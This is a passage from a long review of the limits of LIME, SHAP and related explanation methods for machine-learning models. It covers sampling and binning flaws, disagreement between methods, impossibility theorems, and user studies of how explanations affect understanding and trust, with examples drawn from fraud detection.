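Because the standard software ignores correlations between measurements, its samples can include impossible customers, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year-old account. Part of a weight then describes how the model responds to payments the bank will never see. Garreau and von Luxburg add that the bell curves used for sampling fit financial data poorly, because extreme values are more common in that data than in a bell curve.

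Drawing only realistic combinations would solve this problem but create another. Suppose a fraud model uses the customer's age and ignores the age of the account. The two are correlated in realistic samples, so the score is also correlated with the account's age, and an explainer may give weight to the account's age even though the model ignores it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier papers that found this fault in a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations.

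Some patches of a photograph are almost impossible to remove. Sokol and Flach point out that a patch of snow filled with its average colour still looks like snow. The model's score may hardly change, and LIME would then give the snow a low weight even if the model depends on it.

### Combinations of features

The three-flag example showed how a linear surrogate splits a joint effect into two separate weights. More samples and a better width would not remove this error. Fraud models may well depend on such combinations. A foreign payment or a large payment is often innocent, but analysts become suspicious when a payment is both.

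The choice of parts also limits what an explanation can describe. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels photographs as "retro" if they have a sepia tint. No list of patches can explain this, because the tint covers the whole picture.

### Different methods, different explanations

If LIME and SHAP both described the model accurately and answered the same question, they would give the same list of important features. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the numbers themselves, since the methods use different scales. They cared whether the methods agreed on the top features, their order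 and their signs.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the model's output changes as each input changes. They used enough samples to make random noise negligible, so the differences came from the methods. One test used a neural network that rated criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. The methods disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 features, and the disagreement tended to be at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression.

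The methods agreed less on text. Krishna and colleagues compared the top 11 words each method picked for a model that sorted news articles by topic, and most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of them in the same position. But for photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top patches. Gradient methods, which score single pixels, disagreed strongly on the same photographs.

Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong, because they measure different things. All the numbers below correctly describe the model whose score rises by 0.001 per pound:

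| | Payment of £480 | Payment of £520 |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, four bins | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| LIME, five bins | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gradient | +0.001 per pound | +0.001 per pound |

LIME compares the payment's bin with the other bins, SHAP compares the payment with the average payment of £500, and the gradient gives the effect of one more pound. An analyst cannot tell from a chart labelled "reasons for this score" which of these it shows.

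Specialists have no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations either. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 researchers and practitioners and asked which they would rely on. When participants saw a conflict, they favoured Kernel SHAP, choosing it 67% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better. Choosing by intuition defeats the purpose if the goal is to find out whether the model is doing something unexpected. Among the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, only 14% suggested measuring fidelity. Measuring fidelity would also require choosing among many measures, and according to *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, users do not know which to pick.

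### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether a feature's weight can tell a user how the model behaves near the case, for example whether a slightly larger payment would get a higher score. Their main theorem covers any method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the weights add up to the difference between the model's score for the case and its average score over the background data. It is linear if, when the model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's weight depends only on its own effect. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

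The theorem also assumes that some of the background data lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave differently near the case than elsewhere, as neural networks can.

Under these assumptions, a rule that uses only the weights does no better than a coin toss, in the worst case, at telling apart any two ways the model might behave near the case, such as rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues score the rule by how often it correctly recognises each behaviour, for whichever model in the family makes it do worst. The two success rates cannot add up to more than 100%, which is the total a coin toss gets with 50% on each.

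The proof constructs models that behave differently near the case but give a feature the same weight. Suppose two fraud models use only the amount, and both give a £500 payment a score of 0.5. Near £500, one model's score rises with the amount and the other's falls. With a single feature, the SHAP weight is the score minus the average score over the background data. The designer can adjust both models' scores for much smaller and much larger payments until each model's score averages 0.3 over that data. Both models then give the amount a SHAP weight of +0.2, so the analyst cannot tell from the weight whether a slightly larger payment would look more or less suspicious.

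This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that SHAP weights are usually uninformative. SHAP still correctly divides up the difference between a case's score and the average, as it is designed to do. SHAP might also be more informative on real models than on the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at typical cases too. For one simple family of curves with a random coefficient, they proved that the weight has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing, both on which way a feature pushed the score and on whether the model was sensitive to it at all.

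The theorem doesn't apply to LIME because LIME's weights are not complete. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, LIME was sometimes much better than guessing on tabular data, though not reliably, and it was close to guessing on images. They used a version without bins that sampled close to the case, whereas the standard software compares a payment with others across the whole range of the data. The standard software's weights can also have the wrong sign for this question, as they did for the £480 payment.

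Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know, then running the model many times to answer that question directly. This can take a lot of computation. In their example, it takes about 20,000 runs to find out with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features. That guarantee also requires a known limit on how steeply the model's output can change.

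### Attempts to repair LIME

Most of the proposed repairs deal with random sampling. S-LIME (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) keeps adding samples until a statistical test indicates that another run would select the same features. This makes the explanation repeatable, but the user can't know in advance how long it will take. GLIME draws more of its samples near the case, whereas LIME draws them uniformly and then gives most of them almost no weight. In its basic form, GLIME converges to the same weights as LIME with fewer runs of the model, so any bias in those weights remains. GLIME also allows other sampling schemes centred on the case, which can make the explanation more local.

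BayLIME, also from 2021, combines the samples with prior knowledge about the weights, which may come from another explanation method. Its results vary less from run to run and depend less on the width, but if the prior knowledge is wrong, the explanation will be consistently wrong. The similarly named BayesLIME gives each weight a margin of uncertainty, which shows readers when two features are too close to rank. The margin does not include uncertainty from the choice of width or bins.

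Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree handles combinations of features by replacing the linear surrogate with a small decision tree, which can express a rule such as "if the payment is foreign and large, the score is 0.85". When explaining a picture, LIMEtree finds, for each end point of the tree, the version with the fewest covered patches that leads there. It runs the model on that version and stores the score, so the tree matches the model exactly for those versions. This guarantee requires each pattern of covered patches to correspond to exactly one picture, so it would not hold for a table with bins, where many different payments share the same pattern. A larger tree matches the model better but is harder to read.

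Another approach changes the model instead of the explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them more often. Data scientists would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. A bank that used this approach would also be changing its fraud model to make the explanations agree.

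### What an operator could notice

An analyst usually sees one bar chart from one run. If a feature is missing, the analyst can't tell whether the model ignored it, binning cancelled out its effect, or it narrowly missed the cutoff for the list. The chart also doesn't show that two flags matter only together, or that some of the samples described customers who couldn't exist. Deliberate deception would be just as hard to spot, and Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can build models whose LIME explanations mislead.

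An operator who opened the same case twice might notice random noise, but some tools fix the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws, so that the chart always comes out the same. Sokol and Flach call this an illusion of stability, since a different seed could have produced a different list. An analyst who compared the £480 and £520 payments might notice that the sign had flipped, but operators rarely see two such similar cases together. If the chart displayed R², a low value would be a warning, but the three-flag example showed that a high value doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes the model.

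The analyst may well notice a bar that makes no sense, such as a large weight on the last digit of the account number, but either the model or the explanation could be at fault. The analyst may therefore reject good advice because of sampling noise, or overlook a real defect in the model by blaming the explanation.

Some tools let the operator change an input and rerun the model, which shows the effect of that particular change without a surrogate. In the three-flag example, the analyst could remove the new-country flag and see the model's actual score instead of estimating it by subtracting LIME's weight. Repeating the explanation with other seeds, widths and bins requires access to the explanation software's settings, which the bank's developers usually have but its analysts do not.

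## What people can learn about a model from its explanations

People can read an accurate explanation without learning anything useful about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested what people learn from explanations in three experiments. Participants chose between two models, repaired a faulty one, and worked out what was wrong with a bad one. Each time, they judged the model after looking at several cases. They never had to accept or reject a single recommendation, which is what a fraud analyst does.

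### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

In the first experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, including giveaway words such as "Posting". They trained another on the same posts with many of those words removed by hand. They then tested both on 819 web pages about each subject, where the giveaway words did not help.

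| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who knew the basics of religion but had no expertise in machine learning. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six posts, with six words in each explanation, and said which classifier they thought would do better in the real world.

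The task had four versions, with 100 people in each. The explanations came either from LIME or from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time until the prediction changes. The posts were chosen either at random or by SP-LIME, which tries to cover as many important words as possible. Participants were good at finding the better classifier in every version, but they did best with LIME explanations of posts chosen by SP-LIME.

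In the second experiment, workers tried to improve the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten explanations and marked words for deletion, and Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each person. Five new workers then did the same for each of the ten resulting classifiers, and five more for each of those, producing 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers had never seen them. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three people could produce a much better classifier in about 11 minutes of work.

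*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) points out that neither experiment had a group without explanations or a test of statistical significance. It is therefore unclear how much the explanations contributed. The workers also already knew enough to do the task, since anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with atheism. A fraud analyst may find it much harder to say whether a model should take into account that a payment is the customer's third of the day.

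### The husky and the wolf

In the third and most famous experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers but no explanations. Eight answers were right. The classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

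| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations lowered the students' trust, which was the right outcome because the classifier was bad. The experiment can't show whether explanations raise trust in a good model, because the students never saw one.

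The study also had no control group. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation, especially since the ten photographs included both exceptions that revealed the pattern. Asking them the same questions twice may also have suggested that their answers should change. Unlike most operators, the students had training in how models go wrong, ten cases to compare and no deadline.

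Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, repeated the husky test with the control groups it had lacked, and measured understanding instead of trust. Online participants studied photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers to new photographs without seeing any explanations. While studying, some participants saw no explanations, some saw heat maps of the parts of each photograph the model had used, and others saw dummy heat maps. The dummy maps highlighted whatever was eye-catching in the photograph and contained no information about the model.

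By the last of three sessions, participants who had studied without explanations correctly predicted 63% of the model's answers, and those with dummy maps predicted 61%. The groups with real heat maps, from six methods, scored between 68% and 84%. Explanations can therefore help people discover this kind of flaw, even if they have no training in machine learning. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, but participants reached 78% with a related method that covers patches of the image and records how the model's score changes.

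### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output on a new case. Researchers call a test of this ability forward simulation, and it is easy to design badly. If participants see an explanation of the case they have to predict, it may reveal the model's output. If the model is usually right, participants can do well by solving the task themselves and ignoring the model.

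Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by testing people on cases shown without explanations, half of which the model got wrong. Students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In a second test, they saw an explanation for one case and predicted the model's output on an altered version of that case.

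Hase and Bansal tested whether five explanation methods helped students predict a model's output on a table of census data and on film reviews. Of the ten combinations, only LIME on the census data produced a significant gain, improving accuracy by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). On film reviews, LIME made a difference of only 1 point, which could easily have been chance. If none of the methods worked and the ten tests were independent, at least one result as strong as the census one would still turn up about 13% of the time. The finding is encouraging for people who work with tables, but it rests on a few dozen students and needs repeating.

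One of the film reviews shows how a list of weights can fail. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and participants had to predict whether it would still do so after three words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary" and "rich" to "vibrant". LIME gave each of the five words it listed a weight below 0.04, against a baseline of 0.91, which suggested that no single word mattered much. But the model rated the altered review as negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right, no better than before participants saw the explanations.

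Participants did not seem to notice when explanations failed to help. They rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did", and for the film reviews they gave LIME the highest average rating of the five methods. Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted the model better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. A bank that asks its analysts whether they find the explanations helpful may therefore learn little about whether they understand the model.

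Alqaraawi and colleagues ran a similar test on images with 64 people from technical backgrounds. Participants predicted whether a neural network would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs, after studying 12 similar examples for each one. Half saw the examples with saliency maps (heat maps of this kind). The maps raised the share of correct predictions from 55% to 61%, which is less than one extra photograph out of 14.

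Participants were too optimistic about the network with or without the maps. They expected it to be right 67% of the time, but it was right on 43% of these photographs. They predicted 79% of its correct answers but fewer than half of its mistakes. The maps did change what people noticed. Those who saw them were more likely to mention legs, ears and outlines, and less likely to mention the background or colour. But knowing that a network responds to a horse's legs isn't enough to predict whether it will recognise another horse.

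The table below compares these results with those from Colin and colleagues' three tasks. The ranges for Colin and colleagues cover the six heat-map methods in the last session. Hase and Bansal's starting figures are averages over all their participants.

| Study and task | Correct predictions without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues, huskies and wolves | 63% | 68–84% |
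| Colin and colleagues, two similar kinds of leaf | 79% | 80–86% |
| Colin and colleagues, photographs the model often misclassified | 59% | 54–63% |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues, cats and horses | 55% | 61% |
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on census data | 71% | 82% |
| Hase and Bansal, LIME on film reviews | 63% | 64% |

The largest gain came with a model that had one simple, visible flaw. Heat maps did not help with photographs that the model often misclassified, such as those of two similar fox species. A heat map can show that the model relied on the fox's face, but not what about the face led to the wrong classification.

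### Learning from the model's mistakes

People may learn more about a model if they also see explanations of cases it got wrong. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023) showed explanations of a neural network to 46 people with experience in machine learning or data science. The network sorted homes into low, medium and high prices. 24 participants used LIME and 22 used SHAP. Participants first saw three explained examples, all of which the network had classified correctly, and predicted its output for two homes it had misclassified. They then saw explanations of mistakes and borderline cases, and predicted the network's output for the same two homes again.

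Participants' share of correct predictions rose from 42% to 65% with LIME and from 34% to 52% with SHAP. Random guessing among the three classes would give 33%. Some of the gain may come from practice, because participants saw the same homes twice and no group worked without explanations. A bank could still easily try this in training by showing analysts explanations of some mistakes as well as successes.

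Several LIME users were confused when the ranges on the chart changed from one home to another in the same price class. The ranges changed because of how LIME puts measurements into bins. Charts that changed scale misled SHAP users, because a tiny effect could have a long bar. About three quarters of all participants said the explanations did not give them enough information to deal with a new case.

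Jalali and colleagues also hid the names of the features, calling them F1 to F5, after participants in a trial run read their own views about matters such as crime into the explanations instead of using what the charts showed. An analyst who sees "new country" at the top of a list may do the same, and end up with a stronger belief about fraud without understanding the model any better.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

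These studies used explanations of unknown accuracy, so poor results could come from either the explanation or the reader. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the AI. They showed 200 people line graphs that the simulated AI sorted into two classes, according to whether a certain stretch of the line contained a peak or a valley. A heat map marked the stretch, but participants had to work out what to look for there. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers to 20 more.

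| Overlap between heat map and the stretch that mattered | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy mattered, since people learned almost nothing from maps with an overlap of 70% or less. (Overlap measures the position of a highlight, so it isn't comparable with a fit score such as LIME's R².) Even with perfect maps, some people predicted the AI very well while others stayed close to chance, and only about a quarter could name the rule. People's own ratings of the explanations tracked their performance only when the maps were fully correct. With flawed maps, which operators are likely to get, people's sense that they understood the AI did not show whether they did.

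Some researchers have replaced human participants with language models to make such tests cheaper. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models examples of a text classifier's answers, with or without LIME weights, and had them predict its answers to new texts. The explanations slightly improved the predictions of most of the language models. But on several datasets, the language models matched the classifier on over 70% of texts even when given only the class names. They seemed to be classifying the texts on their own instead of working out what the classifier would do.

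*On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people can predict a model more easily when it behaves as they expect, which can make an explanation method look better than it is. Operators most need to understand a model when it does something they would not expect.

### Flaws that people spot and flaws they miss

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) is a systematic review of 68 user studies that looks at when saliency maps help. Of the 47 studies with a comparison group that saw no explanations, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some result with no effect and 30% some harm. These figures add up to more than 100% because many studies had mixed results. About one study in ten used LIME.

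Explanations helped most consistently in studies where people looked for a bias in the model. A spurious cue, such as the snow behind the wolves, appears with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. Saliency maps can expose such a cue if it occupies its own part of the picture. They helped much less with models that had learned from wrongly labelled data or that confused similar-looking classes, because such a model may rely on the right part of the picture and still give the wrong answer.

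Participants in the husky studies could also see the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested what happens when people don't know which cue to look for. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew in advance which spurious cues the classifier might rely on. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds, including heat maps.

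Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect that a classifier relied on a spurious cue. With the warning, the only explanation that helped was a score for how much the model depends on a concept that the user names beforehand, and it helped only with visible cues. Müller reads the heat-map results more favourably, because people who saw the maps were less likely to recommend a biased model, even though they didn't reject it outright.

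Adebayo and colleagues also compared heat maps from sound and faulty models without human participants. In one test, the faulty model relied on a hospital's tag on an X-ray instead of the bones. Heat maps could reveal a visible cue like this in images that contained it, but they did not reliably expose the fault when the images lacked it. The maps also produced false alarms, highlighting spurious cues for models that did not use them. An inspector therefore has to suspect the tag, find X-rays that carry it and then confirm by some other means that the model uses it.

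### Auditing a model and checking one recommendation

An auditor who uses SP-LIME reads only a few explanations, but later auditing methods draw on many more. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes SpRAy, which groups the heat maps of many images so that an auditor can see the different strategies a model uses. Such audits can catch spurious cues that a test score misses, like those in the newsgroup posts. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), newer methods also compare a model's heat maps with those of another model trained to detect a suspected cue.

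An auditor can choose the cases, test a suspicion on new ones and ask for the model to be retrained. Auditors also make mistakes. In interviews that Müller reviews, some AI developers stopped looking for other faults after a few examples seemed to confirm the first. But auditors have time to look again, and one discovery can improve the model's predictions from then on.

A fraud analyst with one flagged payment needs to know whether the model is right about that payment. Knowing that the model uses a bad cue doesn't reveal which of its answers are wrong. In the husky experiment, the classifier answered "wolf" for five of the ten photographs, each time because of the snow in the background, and four of those answers were right. A student who rejected every answer that relied on snow would have caught one mistake but also rejected four correct answers. The reliance on snow was still a good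 reason for an auditor to reject the classifier as a whole.

A model can also use sensible features and still be wrong, which is an equally serious problem. Müller found no convincing evidence that saliency maps help people classify ordinary images, whether the task is easy or hard. When the maps did help with classification, the AI was usually right, whereas in tasks about the model itself they helped mostly when it was wrong. An operator deciding a single case does not know in advance whether the AI is right.

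## Whether explanations raise stated trust

People tend to report slightly more trust in AI systems that come with explanations, but the size of the difference varies a great deal between studies. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Their abstract calls this moderate, but the scale they use in the paper classes anything from 0.1 to 0.3 as weak. At this correlation, differences in explainability are associated with about 4% of the variation in trust. If every study had compared two groups of equal size, a random person who saw explanations would have about a 61% chance of reporting more trust than a random person who didn't, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

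Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Their figure for the spread implies that the true correlation lies between about 0.01 and 0.38 in 95% of settings like these, so in some settings explanations make almost no difference. A bank could not tell from their analysis which settings those are, because they report no tests of whether the link depends on the kind of explanation, the user or the task. Thirty of the studies relied on methods such as LIME and SHAP. Sixty measured trust by questionnaire. The other 30 used interviews and observation, and it is unclear how these yielded correlations that could go into the same average.

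A pooled correlation also can't show that explanations cause trust. Atf and Lewis selected studies that reported statistics such as composite reliability, which researchers calculate for questionnaire scales, so some of the correlations probably come from surveys in which the same people rated both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. Someone who likes a system may rate it highly on both. To find out whether a list of reasons would raise a fraud analyst's trust, researchers have to show the list to some people and not to others.

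### Experiments that added explanations

De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, did this with LIME. In their study, 211 people played a game in which an AI advised them whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms. One group saw LIME's weights, another saw only the advice, and a third saw counterfactuals, which are examples of how a slightly different mushroom would have changed the AI's answer. Everyone played twice, once with a 96% accurate model and once with a 60% accurate one, and learned after each choice whether it was good.

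On an eight-item trust scale from 0 to 7, the LIME group averaged 4.98 and the group without explanations 4.50, a significant difference. Counterfactuals made no significant difference. On a single question that asked directly about trust, the LIME group again scored 0.48 points higher, but the answers varied more and the effect was not significant. One of the eight items was "transparent", which people might rate higher after seeing LIME even if they trusted the AI no more. That item would have had to rise by almost four points to produce the whole 0.48-point difference on the scale, so it probably explains only part of it. The model's accuracy affected trust far more than LIME did, with average scores of 5.34 for the good model and 4.05 for the poor one.

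Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of a tool that helps people tune a process, trust rose significantly whether the explanations were rules, pictures or text. With rules, the total questionnaire score rose from 56.4 to 59.9. Participants' ratings of their familiarity with such systems also rose, so some of the gain may have come from practice. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's choices lowered trust compared with no explanation, although the agent was trustworthy. Shorter explanations of why the agent had chosen one action instead of another led to more trust than the full ones. The paper suggests that long or complicated explanations may put people off.

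### Good reasons or any reasons

There are two common accounts of why an explanation would raise trust. On the content view, people judge the reasons, so a sensible reason raises trust, a silly one lowers it and an empty one does nothing. The doctor in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, who checks the listed symptoms against medical knowledge, fits this view. On the presence view, offering reasons makes a system seem more competent, whatever the reasons are. Researchers can separate the two by giving people explanations that contain no information.

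The presence view draws heavily on a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go ahead of people to copy five pages, and 60% agreed. When the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with a mock-up of an app that recommended meals for losing weight. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan a diet for a mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones that described how the app used details such as weight and height, and ten saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Two of the ten people without explanations agreed that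 they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and all ten who saw real ones. When the app recommended a salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, but nobody without explanations did.

This looks like strong support for the presence view, although the groups were so small that Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests. The content may also have mattered, since six people strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm after real explanations and only three after empty ones. One of the "empty" explanations told users that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

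Meaningless explanations did not raise trust when people could easily check the AI's answers. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students 40 photographs that a simulated classifier had labelled as cats or dogs, with either 95% or 70% accuracy. Some students saw boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, others saw boxes around background or nondescript fur, and the rest saw no boxes. The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right about 50 new photographs and estimated its overall accuracy.

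Students who had seen the meaningless boxes expected the classifier to make more mistakes than students who had seen none, although it had been equally accurate for both groups. Meaningful boxes did not significantly raise expectations above those of students without boxes, so the results support only half of the content view. However, Nourani and colleagues measured perceived accuracy and assumed that trust would follow it. They also had students rate every set of boxes, which forced them to think about the content, whereas an analyst with a queue of payments might not look so closely.

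A box that seems meaningless may still describe the model correctly, if the model relies on the grass behind the dog. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, therefore varied both the fidelity of the explanations and the accuracy of the model. Their 286 participants judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, first alone and then with a classifier's help. The classifier was 97%, 76% or 3% accurate. The worst one was a copy of the best, trained with the labels reversed. Some participants saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that had influenced the classifier most, some saw them on four random words, and others saw none. The table gives their average trust on a scale from 1 to 5.

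| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Most influential words | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Highlights did not raise trust in any of the three classifiers. Both kinds of highlights lowered trust in the best classifier, and highlighting random words also lowered trust in the middle one. Accuracy again had the largest effect on trust. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a classifier to reason as they do and are disappointed when they see which words it relied on, while people who see only correct answers are not disappointed in this way.

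The presence view fit the results of the diet study well and those of the other two badly. One difference is that people can see whether a photograph shows a cat, whereas the diet planners could not tell whether a meal plan would work and had little besides the explanation to go on. The stakes may also matter. Papenmeier and colleagues note that in the photocopier experiment, people paid more attention to the reason when the request was larger, and a real reason then worked better than an empty one. An analyst's decisions have consequences, which should encourage attention to the reasons, but the analyst may not learn for weeks whether a flagged payment was fraudulent. It is therefore hard to say which of these experiments an analyst's situation resembles more.

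Another experiment partly supports both views. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US state pension in made-up cases. During practice, an AI assistant gave some of them useful explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should claim later. It gave others empty ones, such as that the right age depended on the factors provided. In a later test without help, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 years after empty explanations and 2.87 after no explanations.

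The two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the assistant, so one could not tell from satisfaction which explanations had taught people anything. But people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people given none, which we would not expect on the presence view. Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction, and trust might respond differently. They also describe an experiment by Liu in which empty explanations raised trust only when people thought a human had written them, so the photocopier result may not fully apply to machines.

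### Stated trust and influence on decisions

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so an explanation can change one without the other. Kartikeya (2021), in *Examining Correlation Between Trust and Transparency with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, measured both in a small study of LIME. Fifty online workers read 15 restaurant reviews and guessed each reviewer's rating, from one to five stars. They then saw a model's guess and could change their answer. Half saw only the guess, and half also saw LIME's list of influential words, with those words highlighted in the review. Kartikeya counted how often people moved closer to the model's answer, excluding cases where they already agreed with it.

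| Model's guess | Moved closer, guess only | Moved closer, with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Right (6 reviews) | 33% | 60% |
| Slightly wrong (6 reviews) | 33% | 56% |
| Badly wrong (3 reviews) | 50% | 65% |

In all three groups of reviews, LIME users moved towards the model's guess more often than people who saw only the guess, and Kartikeya reports that all three differences were significant. But LIME users did not report more trust in the model. They averaged 4.50 on a seven-point questionnaire, against 4.71 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. A bank that ran only the questionnaire would conclude that LIME had no effect, although it had changed many decisions, including some on which the model was wrong.

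It is hard to attribute this influence to LIME, because the LIME screen also showed how confident the model was in each star rating, and the plain screen did not. People may have followed the confidence figures and ignored the words. The result also needs repeating, because each group had only 25 people and the tests were one-tailed, which makes significance easier to reach. The figures for badly wrong guesses are hard to interpret too. Someone who has given five stars can only revise downwards, so any change counts as movement towards a model that guessed one star. This may be why the figure was as high as 50% even without LIME.

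Papenmeier and colleagues found a similar split with their best classifier. People who saw highlights of the words that most influenced its decisions reported less trust than people who saw no highlights. But they switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one in 36% of the possible cases, compared with 6% for people without highlights. The classifier made so few mistakes that each person had about one opportunity to be misled, so both percentages rest on few decisions. Papenmeier and colleagues call the behavioural results ambiguous.

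Explanations may also raise stated trust without making people follow the AI more often. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then showed them the answers of a supposed AI that was right half the time. Half the participants also read invented explanations, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of each song. Their median trust score was −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 for people without explanations, but both groups switched to the AI's answer in only 8% of disagreements. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and none of the differences between the groups was significant. The researchers had said that the AI knew only the artist, country and lyrics, but no participant pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery.

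### Generated text beside explanation charts

Developers can now use a language model to describe explanation charts, such as those from LIME, in plain words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested this with 128 people and seven charts, including a LIME chart for heart-attack risk. Every participant saw each chart once alone and once beside text by GPT-5.6 Sol, which described how to read the chart and what it meant in that case.

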